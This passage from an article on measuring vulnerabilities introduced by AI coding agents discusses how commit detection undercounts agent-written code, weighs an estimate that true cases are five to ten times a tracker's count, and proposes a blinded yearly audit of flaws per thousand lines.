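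A tool's count also depends on how researchers identify its commits. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that a single detection method can undercount Claude Code's commits by a factor of up to 30, because the tool usually signs the commit message instead of committing from its own account.

Even a complete count of AI-introduced vulnerabilities would not show how common they are without a measure of how much AI-written code could have contained them. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* offers a possible starting point, reporting 1,127,201 commits by Copilot's agent and 850,157 by Claude Code in one snapshot of public projects. But commits vary widely in size, and many of these projects may never have had an advisory, even if their code is flawed.

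The same study traced ordinary bugs to the commits that introduced them. The rates for three agents, including Claude Code, were 0.33 to 0.56 times the baseline. The lower rates may be partly because people have had less time to find bugs in recent code, so they are weak evidence that agents write better code.

### Is the true number five to ten times higher?

Zhao estimates that the real number of AI-introduced vulnerabilities is five to ten times the Radar's count of 74, or 370 to 740. The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* explains his reasoning with the example of OpenClaw, which had more than 300 advisories and appeared to be heavily vibe-coded. The Radar could confirm only about 20 cases because most traces of AI had been removed.

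If AI introduced all 300 of OpenClaw's flaws, adding the missing 280 would raise the Radar's total from 74 to 354, which is 4.8 times the original. One project would then account for nearly all of the lower estimate. OpenClaw is also a poor guide to other projects, because Zhao chose it as an example of a project whose AI traces are mostly gone.

The Radar's coverage suggests a similar range. It found a fix for only 24% of the advisories it scanned. If AI-introduced flaws are equally common in the rest, the total would be 325 cases rather than 78. If half of all AI-written code also lacks a recognisable mark, the total doubles to 650, about eight times the Radar's count. Zhao's estimate is therefore plausible, but both assumptions are guesses. For example, many advisories without a public fix concern closed-source products, whose makers may use AI more or less than open-source developers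 do.

Even 740 cases would be 1.6% of the advisories scanned. That share doesn't show that AI-written code is safer than human code, because many of the other advisories concern code written before coding agents existed. Zhao warns against treating the confirmed cases as a ratio, since the Radar can't identify who wrote the code in the other advisories.

### Measuring flaws per line of generated code

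Vulnerability records linked to AI-written code can increase even while its vulnerability density falls, because the amount of that code is growing. Two studies each have part of a better design than counting records. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) ran static analysis on code immediately before and after each AI-written commit in more than 6,000 projects to identify the issues each commit added or removed. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared probable AI code with matched human code and found that commits involving AI were smaller but needed more changes later, though those changes weren't necessarily security fixes.

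To detect a real change in the code, researchers could draw a random sample of newly generated code every year, along with human-written code of the same age and kind. The same auditors would search both with equal effort, without knowing which code was generated, and people would confirm each flaw. Because AI auditors improve, each year's auditor should also search the previous year's sample in its original form. Suppose last year's auditor found 0.41 flaws per thousand lines in last year's sample, and this year's finds 0.60 in both that sample and the new one. The increase then comes from better searching. If this year's auditor instead finds 0.60 in the old sample and 0.45 in the new one, the newer code has a quarter fewer flaws per line.

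The samples would have to be large. At 0.41 flaws per thousand lines, a 25% reduction would lower the count in 100,000 lines from 41 to 31, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a million lines, the count would fall from 410 to about 308, which would rarely happen by chance. A real study might need more code, because flaws cluster in particular applications. Deng and colleagues' 200 applications contained about 2.9 million lines, so a yearly audit of that size should be enough to detect such a change.

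App-building platforms such as Lovable could provide the generated code for these samples. They already know which code their agents wrote, so researchers would not have to rely on signatures to identify it. The samples could also include private applications that will never have a CVE record.
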